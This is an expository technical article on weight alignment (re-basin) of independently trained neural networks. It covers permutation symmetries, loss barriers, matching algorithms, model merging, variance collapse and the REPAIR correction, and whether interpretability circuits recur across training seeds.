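# Aligning the weights of independently trained neural networks, and whether their circuits survive it

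## Why identical computations can have different weights

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of offsets called biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the rectifier, relu(z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and each number a hidden layer produces is the activation of one hidden unit, or neuron.

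Training starts with random weights and usually adjusts them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD takes small batches of examples in random order and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. The training seed is the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Two people who train the same architecture on the same data with different seeds will usually get networks that perform about equally well. Entry by entry, though, the weights look unrelated. Some of that difference is pure bookkeeping: the two networks may hold similar units in a different order. Weight alignment, also known as re-basin, tries to undo the bookkeeping. It rewrites one network, without changing what the network computes, so that its weights line up with another's. (Despite the word, this has nothing to do with aligning AI systems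 with human values.)

One reason to align two networks is to merge them. If they line up, averaging their weights might produce a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes this as the simplest form of merging and identifies unit order as a major obstacle to it. The other reason comes from interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. A researcher who has spent months studying one network would like to know whether the findings hold for the next one.

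### Reordering the hidden units

Take a network with one hidden layer. It has two weight matrices, so the literature often calls it a two-layer network:

h = σ(W1 x + b1)
y = W2 h + b2

Here x is the input, σ is the nonlinear function, h is the list of hidden activations and y is the output. Hidden unit number i consists of row i of W1 (its incoming weights), entry i of b1 (its bias) and column i of W2 (its outgoing weights). Now let P be a permutation matrix, a square matrix of zeros with a single 1 in each row and column. Multiplying a list by P reorders the list, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ puts it back, so PᵀP is the identity. Define new weights:

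W1' = P W1
b1' = P b1
W2' = W2 Pᵀ

The new hidden activations are σ(P W1 x + P b1). Because σ acts on each number separately, reordering before or after it gives the same result, so these activations equal P h. The output is then W2 Pᵀ P h + b2, which equals the original output, W2 h + b2, for every input. Robert Hecht-Nielsen described this permutation symmetry in 1990. In a deeper network, each hidden layer has its own permutation, and each weight matrix has its rows and columns reordered to match the layers it connects. The order of the inputs and outputs stays fixed, since the first pixel and the first class label have to mean the same thing in both networks.

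A layer of n units has n! orderings, and these counts multiply across layers, so three hidden layers of 512 units allow about 10^3500 orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number at about 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and gives 10^82 as an upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Ordinary training doesn't favour any of these arrangements over another. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*. First, standard initialization draws the weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution, so every ordering of a given starting point is equally probable. Second, gradient descent treats the units alike, so reordering the units of the starting network and training it on the same batches produces the original trained network with its units reordered in the same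 way. The role each unit ends up with therefore depends on the random seed.

### What averaging does to a reordered copy

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the damage. Let

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x).

The function f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x everywhere, because the first term gives x for positive x and zero for negative x, while the second gives zero for positive x and x for negative x. A network can compute it with two hidden units that have incoming weights (1, −1), outgoing weights (1, −1) and zero biases. Swapping the two units changes both lists of weights to (−1, 1). The network then computes −relu(−x) + relu(x), which is the same function with its terms reordered.

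If we average the two networks' weights position by position, the incoming and outgoing weights both become (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. This happens because the same position holds different units in the two networks. Averaging their outputs instead would still give x, since both networks output x.

The weight settings between the original and the swapped copy compute the wrong function. A fraction λ of the way from the original to the swapped copy, both lists of weights are multiplied by 1 − 2λ, so the network computes (1 − 2λ)² x. A quarter of the way along, the output is only a quarter of its correct size. This is easy to fix here, because swapping the units back makes the two weight settings identical. Separately trained networks are harder to align because there is no record of which units correspond, and the networks are not exact copies of each other.

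### Rewritings that are not reorderings

Permutations are the most important symmetry for separately trained networks, but other changes to the weights also preserve the function. With ReLU, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. With tanh, an S-shaped nonlinearity symmetric about zero, one can flip the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, set rescaling aside, arguing that SGD tends towards balanced weights and so mostly fixes the scale, though it does not fix the order of the units.

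These known symmetries don't always account for every difference between the weights of two networks that compute exactly the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the relevant theorems. Under known conditions, tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights up to permutations and sign flips. Relu networks can have further, hidden symmetries. In two-layer relu networks, these arise only in the degenerate case where two units switch on and off along the same boundary.

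The small network above is such a case because both of its units switch at x = 0. For any number c, relu(x − c) − relu(c − x) + c also equals x. If c is not zero, reordering or rescaling the units cannot turn this version's biases into zeros.

These theorems concern networks whose outputs are exactly equal on all inputs, whereas separately trained networks agree approximately, on the kind of data they were trained on. Bürgin and colleagues stress that data often occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so networks with quite different weights can behave almost identically on everything they actually receive. Only experiments can therefore show whether a permutation accounts for most of the difference between two trained networks.

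### Loss barriers and the 2021 conjecture

The usual test runs along a straight line. Write θA and θB for the complete lists of weights of two trained networks, and L for the loss. The loss barrier between them is

max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θA + λθB), minus ½ (L(θA) + L(θB)).

The barrier is the highest loss anywhere on the line between the two networks, minus the average loss of the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity ("mode" here means a trained solution). For the swapped copy above, with squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, the loss is 0 at both ends and 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1. A network that always outputs zero has the same loss as the midpoint.

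The baseline varies between papers. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtracted the average of the two endpoint losses. Entezari and colleagues instead subtract a linear interpolation between those losses. The two methods agree when the endpoints have equal loss. If the loss rises linearly from 0.2 to 0.4 along the line, however, the barrier is 0.1 with the average and zero with the interpolation. Barriers below use the average unless otherwise stated.

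A straight low-loss path between two networks is harder to find than a curved one. By 2018 researchers had joined separately trained image classifiers by curved paths along which the loss stays low. Such a curve doesn't help with averaging the weights, because the average is the midpoint of the straight line between the two networks.

Error can rise along the straight line between two networks' weights even when the networks share an initialization. Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of one randomly initialized network on the same data in different random orders. In all but the smallest of the image classifiers they tested, the error partway along the line rose to the level of random guessing. It stayed flat only when the copies had also shared the early part of training, which was about the first 3% for ResNet-20, a small classifier, and about 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large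 image dataset. Networks with different seeds share neither their initialization nor their early training.

Entezari and colleagues make what they call a bold conjecture. They propose that most SGD solutions belong to a set of networks whose neurons can be permuted so that no loss barrier remains on the line between any two of them. If they are right, most of the seemingly separate valleys that SGD finds in the loss landscape are reordered copies of a single valley.

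The formal version of the conjecture applies only to networks whose layers have enough units, but the required number is not specified. It also covers only solutions that SGD reaches with high probability, so it may not hold for weights constructed another way. Short summaries tend to omit these conditions.

The claim that permutation can connect networks is also ambiguous when there are more than two. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the claim from a strong one. In the weak version, each pair of networks has some permutation that connects it, so network B may need one ordering of its neurons to connect to A and a different ordering to connect to C. In the strong version, a single ordering of B works for both. The strong version would be much more useful for averaging many networks at once.

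Trying all 10^55109 orderings is impossible, so matching algorithms look for a good one by comparing the units' activations or weights. When they fail, a better ordering may still exist. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove for any network of realistic width. A low barrier after matching is therefore evidence that the conjecture holds for that pair of networks, but a high barrier is hard to interpret.

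### Circuits, and whether they recur

The barrier measures total loss, but interpretability researchers want to know which parts of a network do what. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a computational subgraph, meaning a set of features and the weights that connect them. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they found units that respond to curves at particular angles. The weights connecting an earlier, cruder curve detector to such a unit were arranged in the shape of the curve.

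Current work on language models tends to define circuits more operationally. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The components are typically attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and blocks of ordinary hidden units.

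Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component and measuring what changes. They can overwrite an activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. This choice can change which circuit they identify. A drop in performance after ablation suggests that the component was necessary. Restoring the correct activation in an otherwise corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient.

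Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues deliberately presented it as speculative, comparing their claims to three early claims about biological cells, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) observes that the term might mean similar features, similar roles for units or circuits, or a shared algorithm, and that authors rarely say which.

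Models that perform equally well can still compute their answers differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined the language model GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that shared one training recipe and differed only in seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The experimenters overwrote sets of attention heads with activations from another prompt and looked for the smallest set that reliably made the model give that prompt's answer. They tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. The models were 98.9 to 99.8% accurate, but GPT-2 small needed three heads and the others needed two each. When the required success rate was 95%, even the models that differed only in seed varied, with some needing two heads and others three.

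Such differences don't always reflect different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, 15 from each, varying how common the words in the prompts were and repeating each extraction. Circuits from the same model had different connections but were interchangeable when tested on one another's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If extraction can produce different circuits from the same network, then finding different circuits in two networks is weak evidence that they work differently.

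### Three questions about a pair of networks

The claim that two networks are the same after alignment can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A unit in one network corresponds to a unit in the other if both respond to the same inputs, or if their incoming and outgoing weights are nearly the same. Within a layer, some units may have such a counterpart while others don't.

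The loss barrier measures how well averaging the aligned networks works, and it is a single number for the whole network. A few units without partners may barely affect it if the loss hardly depends on them. Conversely, small mismatches in many layers could add up to a high barrier even though most pairs of units look convincing.

To test whether a circuit found in one network works at the matched place in another, a researcher has to follow the matching from the circuit's components to their partners and intervene there. If ablating the partners leaves the second network's behaviour intact, that network does the job somewhere else or has a backup, however good the match looked. In the attention-head example above, any one-to-one matching from the three-head circuit to the two-head circuit has to send at least one head to a partner outside the second circuit. That head might contribute so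 little that it barely counted as part of the first circuit, or it might do something the second network doesn't need. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, notes that when researchers identify a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically do not know whether it exists under a different random seed.

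## How a matching between units is found

In what follows, network A stays as it is and the algorithm reorders the units of network B. A matching algorithm scores how similar each unit in A is to each unit in B, then picks the pairing with the best total score. The scores can be computed from the units' activations or from their weights. A slower alternative compares orderings of B by the loss of the network produced by averaging the weights of A and the reordered B. Ainsworth and colleagues described algorithms of all three kinds in 2022, and later papers mostly use these as baselines.

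### Comparing activations

If two units detect the same thing, they should respond alike to the same inputs. Activation matching therefore runs both networks on n examples and records every unit's activations. For a hidden layer of d units this gives two tables, ZA and ZB, each with d rows and n columns. The algorithm looks for the permutation matrix P that minimizes

‖ZA − P ZB‖²,

the sum of squared differences between A's activations and B's reordered ones. Write ⟨X, Y⟩ for the number you get by multiplying corresponding entries of X and Y and adding up the results. The expression then expands to

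‖ZA‖² + ‖P ZB‖² − 2⟨ZA, P ZB⟩.

Reordering rows doesn't change a sum of squares, so P affects only the last term. The best P therefore maximizes ⟨ZA, P ZB⟩, which equals ⟨P, ZA ZBᵀ⟩. Entry (i, j) of the matrix ZA ZBᵀ is the inner product of the activations of unit i in A and unit j in B. Finding the best P means choosing one entry from each row and each column so that their total is as large as possible, which is the linear assignment problem.

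Suppose each network has two inputs and three relu units without biases. The incoming weights in A are (1, 0) for A1, (0, 1) for A2 and (1, 1) for A3. In B they are (0.1, 0.9) for B1, (0.9, 1.1) for B2 and (1.1, 0) for B3. If we feed in the examples (1, 0) and (0, 1), each unit's two activations are simply its two weights. The inner products are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
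| A2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| A3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

A2 and A3 both score highest with B2, but only one of them can be paired with it. Pairing A2 with B2 leaves A3 with B1 and gives a total of at most 3.2. The best total is 4.0, from pairing A1 with B3, A2 with B1 and A3 with B2.

B2 has the highest inner product with both A units partly because its weights are large, which raises its inner product with almost any unit. In squared distance, A2 is much closer to B1 (0.02) than to B2 (0.82). The one-to-one rule cancels the advantage of large weights, since every matching uses B2 exactly once. Correlations can be used instead of inner products, and they put all units on the same scale. Ainsworth and colleagues found that correlations worked equally well.

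Three units have only six matchings, so we can check them all. A layer of hundreds of units has far too many to check, but the Hungarian algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, finds the best matching without listing them. In the table, for example, we can subtract 0.2 from every entry in the B2 column. Every matching uses that column once, so every total falls by 0.2 and the ranking stays the same. The highest entries in the three rows are now 1.1, 0.9 and 1.8, and choosing B3, B1 and B2 gives us all three at once, so no other matching can have a higher total. The algorithm finds such adjustments systematically, in a time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of units.

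Activation matching needs relatively few inputs, and they don't have to be labeled. *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (Singh and Jaggi, 2019) typically used 100 to 400 examples, and even 25 were enough to beat averaging without matching. Each layer can be matched separately, because reordering one layer doesn't change the activations recorded in another. Once the algorithm has a permutation for every layer, it reorders the rows and columns of B's weight matrices accordingly.

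### Comparing weights

Weight matching does without data. It looks for the reordering of B that brings all of its weights as close as possible to A's. As before, minimizing the squared distance is the same as maximizing an inner product. Let U1, …, UL be the weight matrices of A and V1, …, VL those of B. Ignoring biases, which add similar terms, the quantity to maximize is

⟨U1, P1 V1⟩ + ⟨U2, P2 V2 P1ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨UL, VL P(L−1)ᵀ⟩.

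Each permutation appears in two terms, because it reorders both the incoming and the outgoing weights of its layer. The second term contains both P1 and P2, so the best order for the first hidden layer depends on the order of the second, which depends on the third, and so on.

With one hidden layer there is no such dependence, and the Hungarian algorithm gives the exact answer. With two or more, Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the networks. Their proof shows that a fast algorithm for this problem would also solve the quadratic assignment problem, in which factories are assigned to sites and the cost of placing each one depends on where the others go. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a score arbitrarily close to the best.

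Their practical algorithm handles one layer at a time. If every permutation except Pk stays fixed, the terms that contain Pk reduce to ⟨Pk, Ck⟩, where

Ck = Uk P(k−1) Vkᵀ + U(k+1)ᵀ P(k+1) V(k+1).

This is another linear assignment problem. Entry (i, j) of Ck compares the incoming weights of unit i in A with those of unit j in B, then adds the same comparison for their outgoing weights. The algorithm starts with B in its original order and visits the hidden layers in random order, solving the assignment problem for each. It repeats this until a full pass changes nothing.

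The algorithm must eventually stop, because every change increases the total score and there are only finitely many arrangements. But it can stop before it finds the best one. Let A have one input, two hidden layers of two ReLU units and one output. The weights into its first hidden layer and the weights into its output are both (2, 1), and the matrix between the hidden layers is the identity. Let B be the same network with the units of both hidden layers swapped. The weights into its first hidden layer and into its output are then (1, 2), and the matrix between the hidden layers is still the identity. The squared distance between the two sets of weights is 4. Swapping the units of both hidden layers would reduce it to zero, but the algorithm changes one layer at a time. Swapping just one raises the distance to 6, because the matrices between the hidden layers no longer agree, so the algorithm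 makes no change.

The random order of the layers also matters in practice. Crisostomi found that the interpolated network's accuracy varied by up to 10% with the algorithm's random seed. Crisostomi's own method updates all layers together and allows each P to be a blend of permutations, with non-negative entries and with rows and columns that each sum to 1. At every step it solves one assignment problem per layer, based on the current slope of the total score, and moves each P part of the way towards its solution. It merges pairs of networks about as well as weight matching and gives the same result every time.

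Some older methods, including Singh and Jaggi's weight-based method, make a single pass from input to output and compare only incoming weights. Ainsworth and colleagues give a small example of how this can fail. Two networks have the same weights into their first hidden layer, but later layers use only the first unit in one network and only the second in the other. A method that compares only incoming weights leaves the units where they are, and the averaged network outputs about half the correct value. On two ResNet50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, averaging after Singh and Jaggi's method gave 1.4% accuracy, against 51% after weight matching. Limiting weight matching to one pass reduced its accuracy to about 7%, so much of the difference seems to come from revisiting layers. For the smaller classifier VGG11 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the two methods were less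 than a percentage point apart.

### Learning the order from the loss

Neither of these objectives measures what merging needs, which is a low loss for the averaged network. Gradient descent can't optimize that loss over permutations directly. A permutation can't change by a small amount, so there is no useful slope to follow. The straight-through estimator gets round this with an auxiliary set of weights, θ̃, which can change gradually. Each training step has three parts:

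1. Use weight matching to find the ordering of B that is closest to θ̃.
2. Average that reordered network with A and compute the loss of the result on a batch of data.
3. Compute the gradient as if part 1 had simply returned θ̃, and use it to update θ̃.

The auxiliary weights start equal to A's, so the first ordering is the one weight matching would give. Later steps change it if that lowers the loss.

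Ainsworth and colleagues got their best results with this method, though the other two came surprisingly close. It also needs by far the most computation of the three, since it amounts to another training run, and it requires whatever data the loss uses (labelled images, for a classifier). A drawback for interpretability is that it selects orderings that average well, and these may not pair the units that do the same job.

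### Soft matchings

A permutation gives every unit exactly one partner, so the two layers must have the same width. Singh and Jaggi relax this with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material between two sets of places as efficiently as possible. Each unit in a layer of n units holds 1/n of the material, and each unit in the other network's layer of m units has room for 1/m. A transport plan T gives the amount Tij that goes from unit i to unit j. The best plan minimizes the sum of Tij Cij, where Cij is the distance between the two units' activations or incoming weights. If one layer has three units and the other has two, the plan must split at least one unit between two partners. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that if the widths are equal, some optimal plan is always an ordinary permutation.

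Layers of equal width can still have a soft matching if the objective also rewards spreading. For a table of scores X, the Sinkhorn operator finds the matrix P that maximizes

⟨P, X⟩ − τ Σ Pij log Pij,

where the rows and columns of P must each sum to 1. The second term is largest when P is evenly spread, and the temperature τ sets how much that counts. To compute P, one takes the exponential of every entry of X/τ, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until they all sum to 1. For the three-unit table above with τ = 0.5, A2 gets 0.64 of its match from B1, 0.28 from B2 and 0.08 from B3. With τ = 0.1, about 0.98 comes from B1, and the matrix is almost a permutation.

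These fractions change smoothly with the scores, so the scores can be adjusted by gradient descent. Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022), in *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, used this to adjust the matchings of all layers at once for any differentiable objective. They tried the distance between the weights, the loss at the midpoint between the networks, and the loss at random points along the line between them. The last guards against matchings that give a low loss at the midpoint but a higher one elsewhere. If the temperature is too low, the gradients vanish almost everywhere, according to *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks* (2018), an earlier paper on learning permutations by gradient descent.

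Blending units, unlike reordering them, changes what a network computes, because the relu of an average of two units is generally not the average of their relus. A softly matched version of B therefore computes a somewhat different function even before it is averaged with A. The partner of a circuit component is also less clearly defined when it is 64% of one unit and 28% of another.

### Training a network to do the matching

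One can train a network to predict the matching instead of solving each matching problem from scratch. *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a network, Deep-Align. It takes the weights of two networks as input and outputs a matrix for each hidden layer, which a final step turns into a permutation. Its design guarantees that reordering the units of either input network changes the predicted matching accordingly.

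Nobody has a collection of independently trained networks with known correct matchings, so Navon and colleagues made their own examples. They took a trained network, shuffled its units, added noise to the weights and trained Deep-Align to recover the shuffle. They also trained it on arbitrary pairs of networks, where the only signal was how well its output aligned them. They report alignments as good as or better than those of slower optimization methods. Starting those methods from Deep-Align's output improved their results and sped them up. The main drawback is that Deep-Align must first be trained on a collection of networks, which is hardly worth doing unless there are many pairs to align.

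### Matching more than two networks

If we match network A to B, B to C and C back to A as separate problems, following a unit through all three matchings usually doesn't lead back to the same unit. Crisostomi applied three such matchings, found by weight matching, to a network in turn and measured how far its weights ended up from the originals. The distance was about 41, whereas consistent matchings would give zero.

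One remedy is to pick a reference network and match all the others to it. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), for example, uses weight matching to put trained networks into a common order before training a model to generate new weights. Matchings through a single reference are always consistent, but the choice of reference can greatly affect the result. When Crisostomi merged five small ResNets this way, the accuracy varied widely between references and was as low as 65% with one of them.

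Crisostomi's alternative matches every network to a shared ordering that belongs to none of them, called the universe. If PA and PB map from the universe to A and B, the matching from B to A is PA PBᵀ. Going from A to B to C and back to A then gives

(PA PCᵀ)(PC PBᵀ)(PB PAᵀ) = I,

because each neighbouring pair, such as PCᵀPC, cancels. The merged ResNets did as well as with the best choice of reference. The cycle error is now exactly zero, but that follows from the algebra and isn't evidence that the matched units do the same thing. A set of matchings can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

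A third approach matches each network to an average. MergeMany, from Ainsworth and colleagues, repeatedly matches one network to the mean of the others. With five networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the merged network had 98.3% test accuracy, compared with 98.5 to 98.7% for the originals. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar procedure to align networks with one hidden layer of up to 1,024 units. It represents each unit by its incoming and outgoing weights, averages the units at each position across all seeds, matches every network to the average, and repeats.

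Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, argue that MergeMany starts from a bad target, because the mean of unaligned networks is usually a poor network. They propose merging in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. Using 1,600 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they compared the two methods on groups of four and eight. Pairwise merging gave better accuracy for both sizes, and its lead was larger for groups of eight, where MergeMany deteriorated sharply. The problem didn't show up in the original test, perhaps because that test used MNIST, which is easier than CIFAR-10.

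### Data, running time and failures

For two networks of ordinary size, weight matching is usually the fastest method to try first. Using a single 2017-era graphics processor, Ainsworth and colleagues matched networks with three hidden layers of 512 units in 3 seconds, ResNet50s in 33 seconds, and ResNet20s widened 32 times in just over 3 minutes. Activation matching also requires running both networks on some data. Gradient-based methods vary more in how long they take. OT4P, which searches among rotations and reflections and gradually moves towards a permutation, took about 40 minutes on a VGG11 with layers of 4,096 units, on much newer hardware.

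Activation matching depends on the choice of examples. If two units are silent on every example, their activations are all zeros and the method can't tell them apart. Weight matching ignores the examples, so it gives a large weight full importance even if the input it applies to almost never occurs. Bringing two networks' weights closer together also doesn't always make the averaged network perform better. In Navon and colleagues' experiments with VGG11 on CIFAR-10, the loss barrier was 1.27 with no matching and 1.56 after weight matching.

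Ainsworth and colleagues report that their methods fail in several cases, including when networks are narrow, early in training or trained with an unsuitable learning rate. The architecture can also cause problems. ConvNeXt, an image classifier, has surprisingly few permutation symmetries because many of its filters each process a single channel. In networks with group normalization, which groups units by position and rescales each group, units generally can't be reordered freely without changing the output. With tanh units, a permutation alone misses pairs that match except for a flipped sign.

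### Recovering a shuffled copy

When a matching works badly, it is hard to know whether the algorithm failed or no good matching exists. One way to test the algorithm on a case with a known answer is to shuffle the units of a network, give the algorithm the original and the shuffled copy, and see whether it can undo the shuffle. Ainsworth and colleagues did this a handful of times, and weight matching recovered the exact permutation in three or four passes over the layers.

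Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) ran a larger set of recovery tests in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*. They shuffled the units of a five-layer network with random weights and two ImageNet classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, five times each. Weight matching returned every unit to its original place in all three networks. So did their own method, which solves the same layer-by-layer assignment problems but starts with soft matchings and hardens them in stages. OT4P recovered all of the correct matching on the five-layer network and between 99.3 and 99.7% of it on the classifiers.

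These results show that the algorithms and their code can find an exact match when one exists. They aren't guaranteed to find it, as the two-unit example above shows, but this is a fairly easy test. Once the neighbouring layers are in order, every unit has a duplicate in the other network at distance zero in weights, and in a wide layer the other candidates are usually much further away. The first hidden layer also helps the algorithm, since its inputs are in the same order in both networks. The match can be found even without training, as the network with random weights shows.

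Two independently trained networks contain no such duplicates. There may be no true permutation, because a job done by one unit in A might be divided among several in B, or B might not do it. The algorithm will still return a complete matching, since the assignment problem always has a solution. If all three B units in the earlier example had weights (0.7, 0.7), every matching would score 2.8, and the Hungarian algorithm would return one of them without indicating that the choice was arbitrary.

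Horioka and colleagues' other experiment shows how little the recovery score predicts. They used neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that each store one three-dimensional scene and can render it from any angle. On shuffled copies, weight matching again recovered 100%, and OT4P recovered about 99% at two of its three temperature settings. For each of eight scenes, they then trained two NeRFs from different random starts, matched them, averaged their weights and compared the averaged network's images with the correct ones. The table gives the root-mean-square pixel error on a scale from 0 to 1.

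| Matching method | Pixel error after averaging |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| OT4P (three temperature settings) | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| Weight matching | 0.29 |
| Horioka and colleagues' method | 0.20 |
| Activation matching | 0.16 |

OT4P went from near-perfect recovery to being no better than doing nothing. Weight matching and the new method had tied at 100% on the shuffled copies but were far apart here. The new method's advantage also depends on how many temperatures it uses. It used three, and the error rose to 0.26 with two and 0.23 with five. Activation matching did best, perhaps because it compares the units on inputs that the networks receive. We can't tell from these figures how close any method came to the best possible permutation, because nobody knows what that is.

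A shuffled copy with noise added to its weights, like those used to train Deep-Align, is a harder test, but the correct matching is still known. Every unit in the copy comes from a unit in the original, which isn't true of networks trained from different seeds. Random noise may also be a poor imitation of the differences between such networks.

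## What happens when aligned networks are averaged

In 2021, matching could bring the barrier close to zero only for wide, shallow networks on easy data such as MNIST. Ainsworth and colleagues improved on this considerably in 2022. All three of their matching methods reduced the barrier to zero for pairs of separately trained MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 512 units.

Averaging worked less well for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, where VGG-16 and ResNet20 still had a clear barrier at their standard widths. The barrier shrank as the layers got wider and reached zero for ResNet20s with 32 times the usual width, which nobody had shown before for independently trained ResNets. On ImageNet, matching two ResNet50s of standard width cut the barrier by 67%, but the averaged network was still far worse than the originals. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that extra width would help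 there too.

Merging can lower accuracy even when the loss barrier is zero. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks with MergeMany, accuracy fell slightly, but the test loss was 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the originals. Confident mistakes add heavily to the loss, and averaging had made the network's probabilities more realistic. When they merged two ResNet20s trained on different mixtures of the CIFAR-100 classes, the merged network had a lower loss than either original on the full test set, but not a higher accuracy. The barrier a paper reports can therefore depend on whether it measures loss or classification error.

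### Why deep averages lose their signal

These results seemed to conflict with earlier ones. With Singh and Jaggi's soft matchings, which include activation matching as a special case, averaged ResNet18s had reached only 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the original networks were above 93%. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) traced the difference to something other than the matching.

Take a unit in the first hidden layer of A and its partner in B, and let X1 and X2 be their values just before the nonlinearity. In the averaged network, the corresponding value is (X1 + X2)/2. If X1 and X2 both have variance V across the data, and their correlation is ρ, then

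Var((X1 + X2)/2) = ½ (1 + ρ) V.

Identical units have a correlation of ρ = 1, so averaging them leaves the variance at V. But Jordan and colleagues found that matched units typically have a correlation of about 0.4, so averaging them reduces the variance by 30%, to 0.7 V. If every layer lost that much, about 3% of the variance would be left after ten layers.

The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but measurements show the same pattern in deeper layers. In an averaged MNIST network with 35 layers, the variance was close to zero by the last layer. In VGG networks and ResNet50s, it fell more than tenfold. When the last hidden layers barely vary, the network gives nearly the same output for every image.

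REPAIR restores the lost variance. It sets the mean and standard deviation of each unit's activations at the midpoint to the averages of their values in the two original networks. Jordan and colleagues insert temporary normalization layers, run about 5,000 training images through the averaged network to measure its activations, and then fold the resulting scales and shifts into the ordinary weights. The final network has the same architecture as the originals and needs no retraining. The table shows the accuracy at the midpoint after matching.

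| Networks averaged | Without REPAIR | With REPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet20, 8 times wider, batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet20, 8 times wider, layer normalization, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50, twice as wide, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet18s had 95.5% accuracy, so REPAIR removed most of the damage. With a simpler version of the correction, averaged MNIST networks of up to 27 layers stayed above 90% accuracy, compared with up to six layers without it. Rescaling units one at a time can't add information about the image, so the faint activations must still have distinguished the classes fairly well.

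The two ResNet20 rows explain the conflict with Singh and Jaggi. Batch normalization, the standard choice in ResNets, rescales each unit using statistics stored during training. These statistics are fixed at test time, so they don't adjust when averaging shrinks the activations, and the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. Layer normalization recomputes its scale for every input, which probably stops the build-up. Ainsworth and colleagues used layer normalization in their CIFAR networks. They used batch normalization in their ImageNet networks, but recalculated its statistics after averaging, as Jordan and colleagues had suggested to them.

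REPAIR complicates the evidence for the 2021 conjecture, because the conjecture is about networks on the straight line between two sets of weights, and rescaling the units moves the network off that line. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this, but think some such correction is necessary at practical widths unless the networks use layer normalization. Even with REPAIR, the barrier for ResNet50 on ImageNet was 20 percentage points of error, or 13 for the double-width version. *Rethinking Model Re-Basin and Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) found that changing the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or initialization during training could make the activations collapse less.

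### When the match appears during training

Ainsworth and colleagues couldn't find low-barrier matchings early in training. They concluded that linear connectivity emerges gradually as networks learn. Later work suggests that good matchings exist much earlier, but that weight matching can't find them.

A permutation found at the end of training can also be applied to earlier versions of the same networks. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) applied it to the untrained starting weights and found that it connected them too. That is a weak test on its own, because untrained classifiers are roughly at chance level and have little accuracy to lose. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* tested the whole of training, using VGG-16 networks with layer normalization on CIFAR-10. The error barrier between the trained networks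 was around 70 percentage points without a permutation, while applying the final permutation gave a barrier of 3 to 8 points at every stage of training.

When the researchers instead ran weight matching on the partly trained networks, it failed until about epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A good permutation existed all along, because the one found at the end of training also worked on the partly trained networks. Weight matching probably failed because it depends on large weights, which develop late. Deleting the smallest weights before matching made no difference, but deleting weights at random made the matching worse. Weight matching succeeded earlier in training on layers near the input than on later ones, which fits other evidence that the early layers settle first. Activation matching was generally more reliable across these settings.

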